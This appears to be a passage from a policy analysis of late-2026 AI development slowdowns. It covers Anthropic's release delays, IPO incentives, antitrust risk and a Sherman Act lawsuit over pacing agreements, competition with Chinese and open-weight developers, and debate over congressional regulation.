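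Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went on sale in the autumn, so the delay cost no immediate revenue from either model. But there is some independent reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, and warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

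The same post cites a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic slowed down alone during the same months it dropped its general promise to do so.

These delays suggest that a developer can slow down at least somewhat without its rivals. They do not show that it could stop for a year, which is closer to what Anthropic feared under its old policy. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

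Share listings add another incentive, which pushes in more than one direction. Anthropic went public in November, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in the summer. Clubic puts the expected valuations at $1 trillion or more, and Mills pointed out that only better models can justify them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between raising money to build stronger AI and asking for it to arrive more slowly.

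Some critics think the warnings were meant to promote the share sale, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and therefore valuable. Amodei's first essay came two months before the listing, which fits that theory. His second came eleven days after the listing, too late to raise the offer price, although executives still care about the share price after a listing.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because other news could explain it. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei had also described Claude replacing software that the company used to get from outside suppliers, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell.

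### Competition law

American law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace, because the Sherman Act forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that the alleged victims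 are paying subscribers, who might get less for their money if models improved more slowly.

Lawyers disagree about how strong such a case would be. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and is therefore legal. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly, and that they would be in a stronger legal position if they had agreed on safety tests and releases had slowed as a result, instead of announcing that they want to slow down.

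AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. The companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Hanley and Rao are equally hostile on anti-monopoly grounds, calling the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

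An older case gives their suspicion some support. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that met to set a common safety standard could likewise settle on a low one.

A law would avoid most of this difficulty, because a developer that waits 60 days to comply with a statute has not made an agreement with anyone. Companies might also reduce the difficulty by adopting common limits individually, as Pachocki suggests, although courts can sometimes infer an agreement from what rivals say and do.

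### Developers outside the agreement

A pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In his November essay, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their pace and each waiting period delayed the next American model by its full length, a 60-day wait for each of three generations would use up six months of that lead, and a 90-day wait would use up nine. The lead could disappear well before anyone had finished the safety work it was supposed to allow time for.

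That calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Followers learn from leaders, partly by training on the answers of the leaders' models, so they would slow down too if the leaders did. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and especially doubts that Chinese developers would go on to push the frontier far by themselves. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by stopping unauthorised copying of American models.

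Those measures may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Trump also refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

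Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a separate problem because they can be dangerous without being the most advanced. If an open model lags the frontier by a year, an ability that frightens developers today will be freely available next year, without the safeguards of a hosted service. Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier and calls for using the time before then to strengthen defences. But he doesn't want frontier safety rules to restrict open models, and OpenAI has signed a letter supporting such models. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them. A limit on the frontier could postpone the first dangerous model and give defenders longer to prepare, but dealing with the open models that later match it would require other measures.

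### Congress, and the case against acting too soon

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. In September, Lehane had said that several serious proposals were taking shape and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. At the end of November, Amodei had still offered only an outline of a bill. He also supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and permanently ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

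A bad law could leave people less safe than no law. Amodei himself argued in June that rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) feared that early pressure to follow even voluntary standards could hinder better ones. He wanted companies to try out rough safety practices and revise them often, as they do with their products.

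Limits based on the proposed yardsticks could easily go wrong. A statute that limited pretraining loss, for example, would push developers towards reinforcement learning, and Congress might take years to correct it. A regulator with the power to change the measure could respond faster, but companies would also have more to lobby over. Mowshowitz also worries about how companies comply. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, so a developer can apparently give the government one document and run its business by another.

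The argument for waiting to regulate AI was stronger when the dangers were hypothetical. Amodei now thinks they are clear enough to justify binding rules. He also no longer asks anyone to rely on companies like his, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".
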